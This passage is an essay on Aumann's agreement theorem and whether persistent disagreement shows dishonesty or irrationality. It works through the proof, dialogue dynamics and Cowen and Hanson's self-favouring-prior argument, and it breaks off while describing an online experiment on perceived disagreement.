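# Whether persistent disagreement reveals dishonesty or irrationality

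## What the agreement theorem proves and what it leaves open

Economists, mathematicians and philosophers have asked for half a century whether fully rational people could discuss a question at length and still disagree. Most of their work goes back to a short paper by the mathematician Robert Aumann, *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Aumann proved that two such people must hold the same opinion on a question if they start from the same probabilities and their opinions are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. This holds even if they have different evidence and never share it.

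The agreement theorem bears on how we judge ordinary disputes because they seldom end in agreement. In a passage quoted on the economics website Econlib, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson say that theory of this kind makes honest disagreement impossible. Whether that follows depends on the theorem's assumptions, which are stronger than popular summaries suggest.

### The terms

Suppose two students, Bob and Carly, are waiting for a class and wonder whether the instructor will be late. Both know that the instructor was late on 20 of 100 earlier mornings, so before considering anything particular to today, both put the chance at 20 percent. This is their prior, the probability an agent assigns before using its particular information. Bob and Carly have a common prior because they would hold the same beliefs given the same information.

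Bob then walks past the station and sees that the instructor's train line has delays. The line had delays on 25 of the 100 recorded mornings, and the instructor came late on 15 of those 25. Bob's probability that the instructor will be late rises to 15/25, or 60 percent. This is Bob's posterior, the probability after updating. A Bayesian is an agent that holds probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule, which here means counting only the mornings with delays and taking the share on which the instructor came late.

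The observations Bob could have made matter as much as the one Bob made. By walking past the station, Bob learns only whether today is a morning with train delays or one without. This divides the 100 mornings into two groups. Economists call the division an information partition and each group a cell. Carly came by another road and has a single cell containing all 100 mornings, so Carly still says 20 percent. But if Bob now says "60 percent," Carly can infer that there are delays, because otherwise Bob would have said about 7 percent, the instructor having come late on only 5 of the 75 mornings without delays. Carly then moves to 60 percent without being told anything about the trains.

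Common knowledge is stricter than the everyday phrase suggests. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows, so the fact is only mutual knowledge. It becomes common knowledge once a student says aloud, "Peter told me he will be late again."

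A person is calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. If Bob is calibrated, the instructor comes late on 60 of every 100 mornings for which Bob says 60 percent. *Agreeing to Disagree* does not require the parties to be calibrated. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) recounts that the statistician Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that Bayesians are calibrated if their prior is correct. Aumann's theorem requires the parties to share a prior, but that prior may be wrong. If Bob and Carly's record of past mornings were full of errors, they would still come to agree, and both would keep misjudging how often the instructor is late.

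### The theorem and its proof

Aumann works with a set of possible states of the world, exactly one of which is the true state. An event is a set of states; "the instructor is late" is the set of all states in which that happens. Each person has a partition of the states and learns only which cell contains the true one. If two people have the same prior, and it is common knowledge between them that one assigns probability q₁ to an event A and the other assigns q₂, then q₁ = q₂. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) calls people with a common prior "like-minded", which is a fair reminder that the assumption is strong.

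The proof is only a few lines long once one can tell what is common knowledge. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives a good picture of this. It has two rows, one for each person, and each row lists all the states, divided into that person's cells. An ant starts at the true state. It can walk anywhere inside a cell, and it can jump from one row to the other at the same state. Let S be the set of states it can reach. The ant's path follows what each person cannot exclude. Bob cannot exclude any state in his own cell, in each of those states Carly could not exclude certain others, in those Bob could not exclude still others, and so on. Something is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state of S.

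Because of the way the ant moves, S consists of whole cells of Bob's, and equally of whole cells of Carly's. Bob's opinion is common knowledge, so Bob would assign q₁ in every one of Bob's cells within S. For each such cell C this means

p(A and C) = q₁ × p(C).

Adding these equations up over all of Bob's cells in S gives

p(A and S) = q₁ × p(S),

so q₁ is simply the probability of A within S as a whole. The same sum over Carly's cells gives p(A and S) = q₂ × p(S). Both numbers equal the same average, and therefore each other. If every class in a school has the same proportion of left-handed pupils, the school has that proportion too, and it makes no difference whether one sorts the pupils by class or by sports team. Aumann published the observation "with some diffidence," since it is mathematically trivial once the framework is in place.

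Two people can know each other's opinions and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states. Bob learns only whether the state is in {1,2} or {3,4}, and Carly learns only whether it is in {1,2,3} or {4}. In state 1, Bob assigns the event {1,4} a probability of 1/2 and Carly assigns it 1/3. Carly knows Bob's figure because he would assign 1/2 in any state. Bob knows Carly's because he knows the state is 1 or 2, and she would assign 1/3 in both. But Carly does not know that Bob knows her figure, because she cannot rule out state 3, where he would not know whether she assigns 1/3 or 1.

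When Carly says 1/3, both of them know from then on that state 4 is ruled out, so Bob would now say 0 in state 3. He says 1/2 instead, which lets Carly rule out state 3 and raises her own figure to 1/2. Carly's remark leads them to agree even though it tells Bob nothing new about the state.

Later work makes it hard to dismiss the theorem on the ground that no real conversation could supply endless levels of knowledge about knowledge. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) treats exchanges with timing frictions, in which the opinions never become common knowledge in the traditional sense. The paper defines common knowledge between one person at one event and the other person at another, instead of between both at the same moment, and under that definition the opinions must still coincide. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*,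 allow common knowledge to be only approximate. They measure the shortfall by two numbers, both zero in Aumann's case, and prove that the distance between the two posteriors cannot exceed a bound that depends on them, so near-common knowledge still rules out substantial disagreement.

"Substantial" here refers to the difference between two probabilities, which is not always what matters. In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) imagine two experts who put the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten billion and at one in a hundred. The experts nearly agree by squared difference, but their disagreement matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to take precautions.

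### How exchanging opinions leads to agreement

Aumann's theorem describes an end state but not how people reach it. In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis described a procedure that leads there. Two people take turns stating their current probability for an event, and each updates on what the other has just said, without giving reasons or describing evidence. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis 2023) restates the result that, with finitely many states, such an exchange always comes to an end with the two people in agreement.

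An example from Liang has nine equally likely states, and the event in question is {3,4}. Bob's cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}. Carly's are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. The true state is 1. Bob knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and one of these three is in the event, so Bob's posterior is 1/3. Carly knows that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and two of these four are in the event, so Carly's posterior is 1/2. When Bob and Carly take turns, the exchange runs as follows.

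| Turn | Announcement | What the speaker would have said in other states | States that remain possible for someone who hears only the announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob: 1/3 | 0 in states 7, 8 and 9 | 1 to 6 |
| 2 | Carly: 1/2 | 0 in states 5 and 6 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | Bob: 1/3 | 1 in state 4 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | Carly: 1/3 | nothing different | 1 to 3 |

Carly learns nothing from Bob's opening 1/3, because Bob would have said the same with the cell {4,5,6}, and Carly already knew that Bob's cell was either that one or {1,2,3}. Bob learns nothing from Carly's 1/2 either. Carly does learn something on the third turn, although Bob only repeats 1/3. If Bob's cell had been {4,5,6}, Bob would have concluded from Carly's 1/2 that the state was 4, the only state in that cell at which Carly would say 1/2, and would have become certain. Since Bob stays at 1/3, Carly rules out state 4 and lowers the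 estimate to 1/3. In Liang's original version, the two speak simultaneously, and both give the same number twice before Carly changes.

The process cannot go on forever, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015), a talk for high-school students. An announcement that teaches the listener something splits one of the listener's cells. The pieces never rejoin, because Bayesians forget nothing, and a finite number of states allows only a finite number of splits. If both parties speak and neither announcement rules out any state that was still possible for a bystander, then both opinions are already common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal. Liang limits the number of steps to fewer than the total number of cells in the two partitions, which here is six.

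A probability does not identify the evidence behind it. Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. A person who sees a single toss land heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and so does a person who sees three heads and a tail. Suppose one person holds 2/3, another holds 1/3, and neither knows how many tosses the other saw. Each has to guess how much evidence the other has, and they may need to exchange probabilities several times before they agree. If both know that each saw one toss, they both move to 1/2 after a single exchange.

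The other assumption is that the listener knows what the speaker might have learned. Carly could interpret Bob's "60 percent" only because she knew he had passed the station. Aumann replies that the assumption loses no generality, because a full description of a state includes how each person gets information in it. This is formally right, but it means the common prior must cover every way either person might have learned things, as well as the question in dispute.

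Anyone judging a dispute from outside usually has only the sequence of stated opinions to go on, which is very weak evidence of dishonesty or irrationality. In their 1982 paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for any number n, there is a rational exchange in which one person says c and the other says d for n rounds before both suddenly settle on c. In their 2023 paper, they showed that any finite list of alternating opinions, however erratic, could be the start of an exchange between two perfectly rational people with a common prior, unless one person claims complete certainty (a probability of 0 or 1) and the other does not immediately agree.

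The proof works backwards from the last opinion. It puts a new opinion at the front of an existing rational exchange by adding extra states, weighted so that the first speaker would announce the desired number whatever cell that speaker was in. The announcement therefore carries no information. If one of the extra states were the true one, the second speaker would recognize this and say 0 or 1. Any other reply rules out the extra states, and the old exchange proceeds as before.

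So a transcript alone cannot prove that anyone is irrational. But the proof shows only that some background exists that would make the conversation reasonable, and for a real quarrel that background may be extremely improbable. Someone who knows what the parties had read and seen can often rule it out.

### Agreement that leaves information unused

In the nine-state example, Bob and Carly reach the same opinion they would have reached by sharing all their evidence. Their two cells overlap in {1,2,3}, which gives 1/3. This does not always happen. Suppose each tosses a fair coin and hides it from the other, and the question is whether the two coins match. Both see heads and say 1/2. They would have said 1/2 whatever they saw, so their opinions are equal and common knowledge from the start, and further rounds will change nothing. Yet they would know the answer if they pooled what they saw. Frongillo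 and colleagues use this case, stated in terms of random bits, to show that agreement does not guarantee accuracy in general.

They also find that two people who nearly agree must be near the estimate they would reach by pooling everything, provided that information has diminishing returns at every stage of the conversation. This means that a second piece of information is worth less to somebody who already has the first. The coins are instead complements, because Carly's coin alone improves nobody's estimate but turns an even guess into certainty when added to Bob's. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) contains a related theorem for private signals that are independent of one another once the answer is fixed, as when two witnesses make unrelated mistakes. When people with such signals agree on their beliefs, they have exchanged all the relevant information. The coins violate this independence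 condition as badly as possible, since if they match, either one determines the other.

People trying to learn from a dispute may therefore need to share their evidence as well as their conclusions. The theorem also sets a lower standard than it seems to, because rational people under Aumann's conditions must end up with the same opinion, but that opinion may be uninformed.

### What follows if the disagreement lasts

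The theorem proves that if certain conditions all hold, two people's opinions are equal. If their opinions stay unequal, then, at least one of the conditions fails. Aumann's statement of the theorem includes some of these conditions, but others are implicit. Aumann remarks that two people's posteriors become common knowledge if they tell each other and "trust each other," and Aaronson adds, in reply to a reader, that the parties' honesty and rationality must be common knowledge. Two honest, rational people may still fail to agree because one suspects the other of being dishonest or irrational.

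Disagreement alone reveals little. In the nine-state example, if Carly stays at 1/2 on the fourth turn instead of coming down to 1/3, the announcements run 1/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, and further talk changes nothing. The failure of any one of six conditions could explain this. The conditions are listed here in the order in which it makes sense to check them.

1. The parties are answering the same question. Carly may have misunderstood it, and 1/2 may be the right answer to the question Carly has in mind.
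2. Each party knows the other's current opinion, and the exchange has had time to finish. Carly may have missed Bob's second 1/3, the one announcement that should have made a difference.
3. The parties have a common prior. Carly's may give state 4 no weight at all and state 3 as much weight as states 1 and 2 together. On that prior 1/2 is correct before Bob's repetition and after it. Whether rational people can differ in this way is itself in dispute.
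4. Each party trusts the other's reasoning. Carly may think that Bob would have gone on saying 1/3 even in state 4, through not having noticed what Carly's 1/2 implied. In that case Bob's repetition excludes nothing, and Carly is right to stay put.
5. Each party updates rationally. Carly may have overlooked the inference, or may have resisted it out of a wish for the event to be true.
6. The parties report their opinions sincerely. Carly may by now believe 1/3 and say 1/2 in order to influence what Bob does.

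The order starts with failures that are easy to detect and discredit nobody, and ends with those that amount to an accusation. It also reflects how some checks depend on earlier ones. One cannot tell whether Carly responded properly to Bob's opinion before knowing that Carly heard it and took it to be about the same thing, and one cannot call a refusal to move irrational before asking whether Carly had grounds to discount what Bob said. More than one condition may fail at once, and the boundaries between them are not perfectly sharp. Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* that if two people shared a prior broad enough to cover everything, they would assign the same probabilities to each reading of an ambiguous sentence, so some quarrels over wording are, strictly speaking, quarrels over priors.

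The theorem does not identify which condition fails when people disagree, and Aumann did not claim that it did. He noted that people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily," which might count as evidence against the view that rational people share a prior. He thought this evidence inconclusive because people can respect each other's acumen and still suspect each other of systematic bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same choice between giving up the common prior and supposing that the parties lack common knowledge of their beliefs or of how they form them. It adds that in some cases, explaining disagreement by a lack of common knowledge looks ad hoc.

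The theorem also does not identify who is at fault. It concludes that two people's probabilities are equal, so when they differ, it does not show which person made the error. Suppose Carly distrusts Bob's reasoning. The fault lies in his reasoning if her distrust is justified and in her judgment if it is not, but their announcements are the same in both cases.

Seeing who gave way does not show who is being irrational or dishonest. Bob never changes his opinion in the nine-state exchange, and he is right not to, because he already knows everything Carly knows. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call such a person an expert. They prove that an expert may rationally repeat one opinion throughout while the other person's opinion changes in any pattern, as long as it never reaches certainty. An onlooker who does not know what the two have seen cannot tell the expert from someone who has stopped listening.

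## The argument that most disagreement is dishonest

One dispute reveals little about the people in it, but the general pattern of human disagreement might reveal more. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) compare that pattern with what the agreement theorem would lead us to expect, and tentatively conclude that most disagreement is dishonest. They mean that people break standards of rationality that they apply to others and deceive themselves about doing so, not that people usually lie when they argue.

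### The pattern to be explained

Cowen and Hanson begin with a list of generalisations about disagreement, and think it very unlikely that most of them are wrong. Almost any two people can quickly find a topic they disagree on. Both usually see themselves as truth-seekers, people who choose their beliefs only to be as close to the truth as information and effort allow. Discussion often fails to bring their views closer, and on politics, morality and religion it can drive them further apart. People dismiss opponents as less able, but seldom defer to those who are plainly more able.

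The disagreements are also predictable. Suppose John and Mary both glimpse a car speeding away. John says that it is six years old, and Mary, having heard him, says three. If both are rational and know this about each other, Mary has already allowed for whatever led John to say six. She should expect his next estimate to be three on average, because if she expected him to say four after hearing her estimate, she would have reason to move to four herself. In practice, Mary can predict fairly safely that John will say more than three, which suggests that he is not making full use of the information in her estimate.

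Disagreement also does not embarrass people much. People often correct a logical contradiction when caught in one, and clever people contradict themselves less, but they disagree with others as often as anyone else does. This counts against the milder diagnosis of the finance professor Jonathan Berk, who said on a Stanford Graduate School of Business podcast (2022) that if a discussion ends in disagreement, "somebody in the room is making a mistake." Ordinary mistakes should become rarer with ability and correction. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a contradiction is visible in one person's own statements, while each party to a disagreement can blame the other for the mistake.

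### Why weaker assumptions do not remove the problem

Cowen and Hanson argue that similar results hold under much weaker assumptions, even though real people are not perfect Bayesians and their opinions are rarely common knowledge in the strict sense. For example, if it is common knowledge only that John thinks the car is at least as old as Mary thinks it is, their estimates must be equal. John and Mary may also reason in different moods or from different starting points. A truth-seeker who does not know which frame of mind is most reliable should want to average over many, which gives Mary another reason to listen to John.

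Small doubts about the other person justify only small disagreements. Suppose Mary would settle on 4.5 years if she were sure that John was honest and had looked properly, but would stay at 3 if she were sure that he was dishonest or careless. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that his report is unreliable in one of these ways, her estimate should be 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 3, or 4.35. If she thinks the chance is 80 percent, it should be 3.3. The theorem's conclusion therefore still roughly holds when she distrusts John a little, but strong distrust can justify staying close to her original estimate.

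Biases need not prevent agreement either, if each person has what Cowen and Hanson call a rational core. They imagine a company with many irrational employees and a truth-seeking Bayesian chief executive, who controls its official statements. The chief executive treats reports from subordinates as data and tries to correct for their biases. Some corrections will be wrong, but two such chief executives, each aware of how the other's company works, would not knowingly go on contradicting each other.

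The analogy shows that biased impressions alone do not excuse a lasting disagreement. It also assumes that the core is in charge and that the other party knows it. Cowen and Hanson end up doubting both assumptions, and suggest that few people have such a core, or that most have one that is only occasionally in control.

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel raised a different objection in an exchange with Hanson on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Suppose two philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. Shackel says that their disagreement is an "idle cog", because adding it as a premise to either philosopher's argument supports and refutes nothing. Hanson's models cover such questions by including "impossible possible worlds", states that a thinker treats as possible without having noticed that they are contradictory. Shackel answers that this counts against the model.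 He is right that the disagreement is not part of the argument about identity, but it can still be evidence about whether someone has argued well. If two people add up a long column of figures and get different totals, both have reason to check their work, although the other person's total is not part of the arithmetic.

### Why they ask about honesty

Cowen and Hanson can relax every assumption except the common prior. Bayesians with different priors can disagree forever, whatever they tell each other. Whether ordinary disagreement is rational therefore depends on which differences in priors are rational, and economists and philosophers have not settled that. Some allow no differences, while others treat a prior like a taste, which can't be mistaken.

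Cowen and Hanson therefore ask whether people meet their own standards. They call a disagreement dishonest when it arises mainly because the parties "systematically violate the rationality standards that they profess" and hold up for others. This lets them put aside the question of which standards are correct.

In ordinary speech, John is dishonest if he calls the car old while believing it is new. Cowen and Hanson reject lying as a general explanation of disagreement, because people strongly feel that they believe what they say, and it is hard to see how they could be so wrong about that. Cowen and Hanson do accept that people debate partly for sport. White and Haghani (2025), in *Can Rational People Truly Disagree?*, quote a similar remark by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that many arguments among academics and politicians are about who will win. But someone who argues to win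 may still believe the position they defend.

Under this definition, whether someone is honest does not settle whether they are rational. People can be dishonest while believing everything they say, and they can avoid the charge by having low standards. Someone who openly thinks it reasonable to favour their own judgement, and never criticises others for doing the same, disagrees honestly even if favouring it is irrational. If favouring one's own judgement is in fact rational, people who do it while condemning it in others are dishonest but may be rational.

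"Hypocritical", which Cowen and Hanson also use, is closer to what they mean than "dishonest". The best defence of "dishonest" is that people call double standards intellectually dishonest. A reviewer who rejects other scientists' papers for having small samples, but publishes work with smaller ones, might be called that without having told a lie. But the criticism normally assumes that the reviewer could see the inconsistency, and Cowen and Hanson think that self-deception usually hides it.

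Their definition is also narrower than the sincerity the theorem requires. In an exchange on Overcoming Bias, the software developer Hal Finney considers someone who pushes a strong position while privately thinking the other side may well be right. The reply is that this may be honest in the colloquial sense but doesn't satisfy the theorem, because such people hide their doubts instead of reporting their actual probabilities. An advocate can therefore prevent agreement without any self-deception or double standard.

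### Priors that favour oneself

People are not born with detailed opinions on everything they will later argue about, since, as Cowen and Hanson point out, there are far more topics than bits of information in human DNA. But a single early belief, that one reasons better or resists bias better than other people, could explain most disagreement. Mood, or the way someone first hears a question framed, gives each person a slightly different opinion on every new topic. Truth-seekers would average these differences away, but people who each think they are the better reasoner will keep them.

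Cowen and Hanson call a prior self-favouring if it leads a person to give their own judgement more weight regardless of the evidence. Suppose Mary and John both glimpse a car. If Mary has perfect eyesight and John is short-sighted, she may give her own glimpse more weight, but John should give hers more weight too. With a self-favouring prior, Mary would trust her own judgement more even if the two were alike in every relevant respect.

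They object that this breaks a principle they call indexical independence. Facts about John's eyesight, education and experience are non-indexical, because they are the same whoever states them. The fact that "I am John" is indexical. Let B be the claim that John reasons better than Mary. If John's prior is self-favouring, then

p(B, given that I am John) > p(B, given that I am Mary).

Indexical independence requires the two to be equal once the prior accounts for the relevant non-indexical facts. How well John reasons may depend on his training, but not on which of the two people is "me". John may admit that if he were Mary, he would think she reasons better. That makes his beliefs consistent, and he and Mary can agree about what each would think in the other's place, but it gives him no reason to think that he is the one who is right. Hanson separately argues against such priors based on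 where priors come from.

Some philosophers defend a special role for the first-person perspective. Michael Huemer argues in *Epistemological Egoism and Agent-Centered Norms*, on Fake Nous, that one's own experiences are the only basic source of evidence. If something seems true to Mary, she has some reason to believe it, but its seeming true to John gives her none until she has grounds for thinking him reliable. Wedgwood (2010) argues in *The moral evil demons* that a person's own intuitions can guide their reasoning directly, while other people's cannot, and that this justifies a "fundamental trust" in one's own perspective that need not extend to people who disagree.

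These arguments are weaker in ordinary disputes than they seem. Huemer adds that all normal people have plenty of evidence that others are reliable about many things, so Mary has grounds for listening to John about the car. Wedgwood accepts that disagreement may rationally lower one's confidence. Having better access to one's own reasons also doesn't mean having better reasons. In *Disagreement and alienation*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson asks whether a racing driver who knows more about their own car than about a rival's is entitled to believe that they will win. The philosopher Berislav Marušić answers that it depends on what the driver knows. That seems right, so knowing one's own car better is not enough. The arguments are strongest for moral questions, where Mary may have no way to check John's reliability except by comparing his judgements with hers.

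### What people criticise in others

Few people have ever considered which priors are rational, so Cowen and Hanson infer people's standards from their complaints. People criticise a school administrator who favours a son for an award, a judge who will not step aside from a case despite having an interest in it, and a manager who trusts their own engineering judgement over their better-qualified subordinates'. The complaint is usually that these people sincerely believe something flattering or convenient without sufficient reason. Cowen and Hanson conclude that most people have self-favouring priors but disapprove of them.

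The examples more firmly support a narrower conclusion, because the administrator and the judge have something to gain and the manager ignores evidence about who is better qualified. Critics could object to how all three behave and still think it reasonable for two equally qualified judges with no stake in a case to stand by their own readings of the law.

People also hold a rival standard, and some of the evidence for it comes from Cowen and Hanson themselves. They observe that people look down on those who agree too easily and lack "the courage of their convictions." Numerous academics told them that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest. After a conference, the economist Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib that few philosophers attach any weight to the fact that smart, well-informed people radically disagree with them. These philosophers may be breaking a standard of reasoning they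 hold, but they might be expected to notice if they were, so perhaps they never held it.

One reply is that courage and independence are admirable for reasons other than accuracy. A scientist who clings to an unlikely theory may work harder and help science as a whole, but that does not make the theory more probable. People also seem to recognise overconfidence as an error when it is someone else's. Cowen and Hanson mention a survey in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field, and few readers would doubt that most of them were wrong.

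An accusation of bias can be effective only if the audience disapproves of bias, so such accusations are evidence of the audience's standards even if, as a sceptic might object, they are self-serving and don't reveal the accuser's own. On balance, the evidence shows that people condemn unsupported self-flattery, but not that they condemn every case of giving one's own judgement extra weight. The charge of dishonesty would cover most disagreement only if they did.

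### Self-deception, and those who know the theorem

Cowen and Hanson argue that people keep self-favouring beliefs, even though they disapprove of them, because such beliefs are useful. A salesman sells more if he believes in the product, and John may lead Mary to think highly of him by thinking highly of himself. These benefits are greater for people who do not notice their own bias. If Mary asks John why he thinks so highly of himself, he will mention a project that went well and believe that this is the reason.

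Cowen and Hanson think self-deception only partly explains persistent disagreement, because academics who accept that disagreement is irrational still disagree, even with one another. These academics know the theory, and it seems they could stop with little effort. Cowen and Hanson infer that most people fundamentally accept not being truth-seekers.

People can easily stop voicing a disagreement, but knowing what to believe instead is much harder. Nobody can agree with everyone, since other people disagree among themselves, and there are many ways to define a middle position. Accepting the theorem also does not make the other person a truth-seeker. Caplan illustrates this on Econlib with George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which Winston Smith reasons that he must be the mad one because his interrogator, O'Brien, has already considered and rejected every idea he could have. Caplan replies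 that the theorem applies only if both men reason this way, and that O'Brien's use of torture is evidence against his credibility. Someone who understands the theorem may therefore have good reason to keep disagreeing with most opponents.

This excuse is weaker when both parties know the theorem and respect each other. Cowen and Pinker were in roughly that position in *Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment* (2025), an episode of Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler. Pinker accepted the theorem but said its assumptions are seldom satisfied. Cowen then said that Alfred Hitchcock's *North by Northwest* was considerably below *Rear Window* and *Vertigo*. Pinker disagreed, and Cowen held to his view, saying he could convince Pinker given enough time. A truth-seeker should not be able to predict so confidently which way another truth-seeker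 will change their mind. The exchange illustrates the pattern well, but it is poor evidence about the cause because it was brief and partly playful, and the two had not settled whether they were discussing taste or quality by some agreed standard.

People can also fail to be truth-seekers without accepting that failure. People who know that they eat too much often continue to do so, and few would infer that they do not care about their health. Continued disagreement among people who know the theorem shows that understanding it is not enough to change behaviour. The claim that they fundamentally accept their failure needs evidence that they could correct their beliefs and choose not to.

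### How rare the exceptions would have to be

Cowen and Hanson call people meta-rational if they seek the truth honestly, form opinions as though they understood the theory of disagreement, and keep to the standards that most people uphold. Two meta-rational people who recognised each other as such would have no disagreements that came from self-favouring priors, though they might still differ about values.

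To estimate how common such people are, imagine a population of N, of whom a fraction f are meta-rational. Each person has C conversations with randomly chosen others, long enough for two meta-rational people to recognise each other. Every conversation involves two people, so there are CN/2 conversations in all. The chance that both people in a conversation are meta-rational is f × f. The expected number of pairs who no longer disagree in this way is therefore

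f²CN/2.

If one in ten thousand people is meta-rational, and two billion people have a hundred long conversations each, the resulting 100 billion conversations should produce 1,000 agreeing pairs. If the same fraction of two million academics is meta-rational, and each academic has a thousand conversations, there should be ten pairs. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, except perhaps in cult-like or fan-like relationships, where the agreement has an obvious alternative explanation. They conclude that meta-rational people are extremely rare unless they cannot recognise each other.

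The numbers support this less well than they seem to. A thousand pairs among two billion people would be very easy to miss, and so would ten pairs of academics, especially since people seldom remark on arguments they don't have. The case against larger fractions is much stronger, because the number of pairs grows with the square of f. If one academic in a hundred were meta-rational, the formula would give 100,000 pairs. Each meta-rational academic would then have about ten colleagues with whom such disagreements had ceased, and somebody would probably have noticed.

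The assumption that meta-rational people can recognise each other is more doubtful. If one person in ten thousand is meta-rational, Mary should begin a conversation with John at odds of 9,999 to 1 against his being so. To reach even odds, she needs evidence that is about 10,000 times more probable if he is meta-rational than if he is not. Even if each of his replies were independent evidence and twice as probable from a meta-rational person, she would need fourteen of them. Until then, neither has much reason to treat the other's opinions as those of a truth-seeker, so two meta-rational people could each take the other for an ordinary stubborn person.

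Cowen and Hanson reply that meta-rational people should be recognizable by how they converse, because their opinions would change unpredictably and those of ordinary people do not. One conversation may not be enough to identify them, since Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 2023 that almost any sequence of opinions can begin a rational exchange. A record across many topics would be more informative, and old friends and colleagues have such records of each other. If meta-rational people also sought each other out, there would be far more pairs of them than the formula predicts. But setting aside fan-like relationships may exclude some real cases, because rational deference to someone who knows much more can look like devotion.

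Cowen and Hanson add that if meta-rational people are this rare, nobody has much reason to think they are one. Caplan comes close to accepting this in a post for Econlib (2018). He endorses Hanson's slogan that "disagreement is disrespect" and describes most of his intellectual opponents as irrational and negligent, though neither stupid nor evil. He faults them, among other things, for not betting on their beliefs. He says the same of most of his allies and admits he is not fully rational himself, but denies being negligent, partly because he does bet. A reader then asked whether he had ever bet on his more extreme positions, such as pacifism or open borders. Cowen and Hanson had warned of this difficulty, since people who look for signs of self-deception can choose the signs that favour themselves.

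### The argument in politics

The agreement theorem concerns facts, but political opponents also differ over values. *Agreeing to Disagree Politically* (Taylor and Bosworth, 2020) extends the argument to values by combining it with the political liberalism of the philosopher John Rawls, who held that citizens should justify basic political rules by reasons that all reasonable people could accept. Taylor and Bosworth describe "Good Bayesian Liberals", who give their own evidence and values no extra weight for being their own. A libertarian and a socialist of this kind could still prefer different societies, but they would agree on what level of redistribution is a fair compromise between the values people hold. If they did not, at least one of them would be favouring their own views or would suspect the other of doing so.

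Taylor and Bosworth offer two explanations for why disagreement persists. People may express political views to show loyalty to a group, since one person's vote rarely changes anything and correcting a mistaken belief takes effort. Alternatively, most partisans may want both the truth and a fair compromise but not trust the other side to want the same. In 1960, 4 percent of Democrats and 5 percent of Republicans in the United States said they would be displeased if their child married a supporter of the other party. By 2010, the figures were 33 and 49 percent.

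Distrust is a serious alternative to dishonesty as an explanation for disagreement, because people who would learn from an opponent they trusted may reasonably ignore one they think is biased. Taylor and Bosworth note that distrust would lead to agreement within parties and division between them, as has happened in the United States, but group loyalty would produce the same pattern. They also say that trusting one's own side more is a form of partiality. That description is fair only if the trust goes beyond the evidence.

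Cowen and Hanson acknowledge that their argument can be reversed. Someone who finds it absurd that reasonable people could never differ over policy may reject the demand for impartiality that leads to this conclusion. Likewise, anyone who is surer that honest disagreement exists than that reason requires indexical independence may reject that requirement. Cowen and Hanson allow this reply, but they hold that people who embrace self-favouring priors must stop criticising others for having them.

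*On Disagreement, Again*, on Overcoming Bias, sets out what Hanson calls a mixed position, which he came to later. He describes his wife waking him to tell him he is snoring. Half asleep, he denies it. She can comfortably disagree with him because she is awake and knows that a half-asleep mind is unreliable on this point. Hanson now thinks that a person with expertise similar to other people's may reject an apparent consensus only after identifying a particularly strong way the topic disrupts most people's thinking. Neither a few weak clues nor a general presumption that opponents must be biased somehow is enough. He suggests that people who believe they have passed this test ask themselves whether they reliably defer to others who seem smarter and better informed.

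## Checking that a disagreement is real and has had time to close

Suppose Ruth and Sam disagree about whether a new railway line will open on time. Ruth puts the chance at 30 percent, and Sam puts it at 70 percent. Before asking whether either is biased, one has to know that they mean the same thing by "open on time", that each knows what the other now thinks, and that they have talked for long enough that they could have reached agreement.

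### The claim and the two opinions

Ruth may count the line as open when trains stop at every station, and Sam when the first train carries a passenger, so both their numbers could be right. The easiest check is to have them write down together what would have to happen, by what date, and who would decide. If the gap then closes, they never disagreed about the railway. Asking people whether they disagree is a poor substitute, because their answers depend on more than how far apart their beliefs are, as Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo argue in *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*.

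The claim also has to be one of fact. "The railway is a waste of money" combines a forecast of passenger numbers with a view about what public money is for, so Ruth and Sam could agree on the forecast and still disagree about the claim. The original version of *The Complexity of Agreement* includes capitalism versus socialism among its examples of disagreement. In a version for economists, Aaronson uses only factual questions, such as who killed Kennedy or who will win the next election, and concludes only that rational people should not disagree persistently about those.

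People are often wrong about what others think. Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2023), in *Cognitive Ability and Perceived Disagreement in Learning*, studied this with 672 people recruited online and matched in pairs. For each pair, a computer picked one of two urns at random. One urn held two orange balls and one purple, and the other held one orange and two purple. The computer drew a ball from that urn 30 times, putting it back each time, and both people saw every colour. After each draw, they each gave their probability that the urn was the mostly orange one, then guessed their partner's answer. They could win a small bonus for accuracy, and they never saw their partner's answers.

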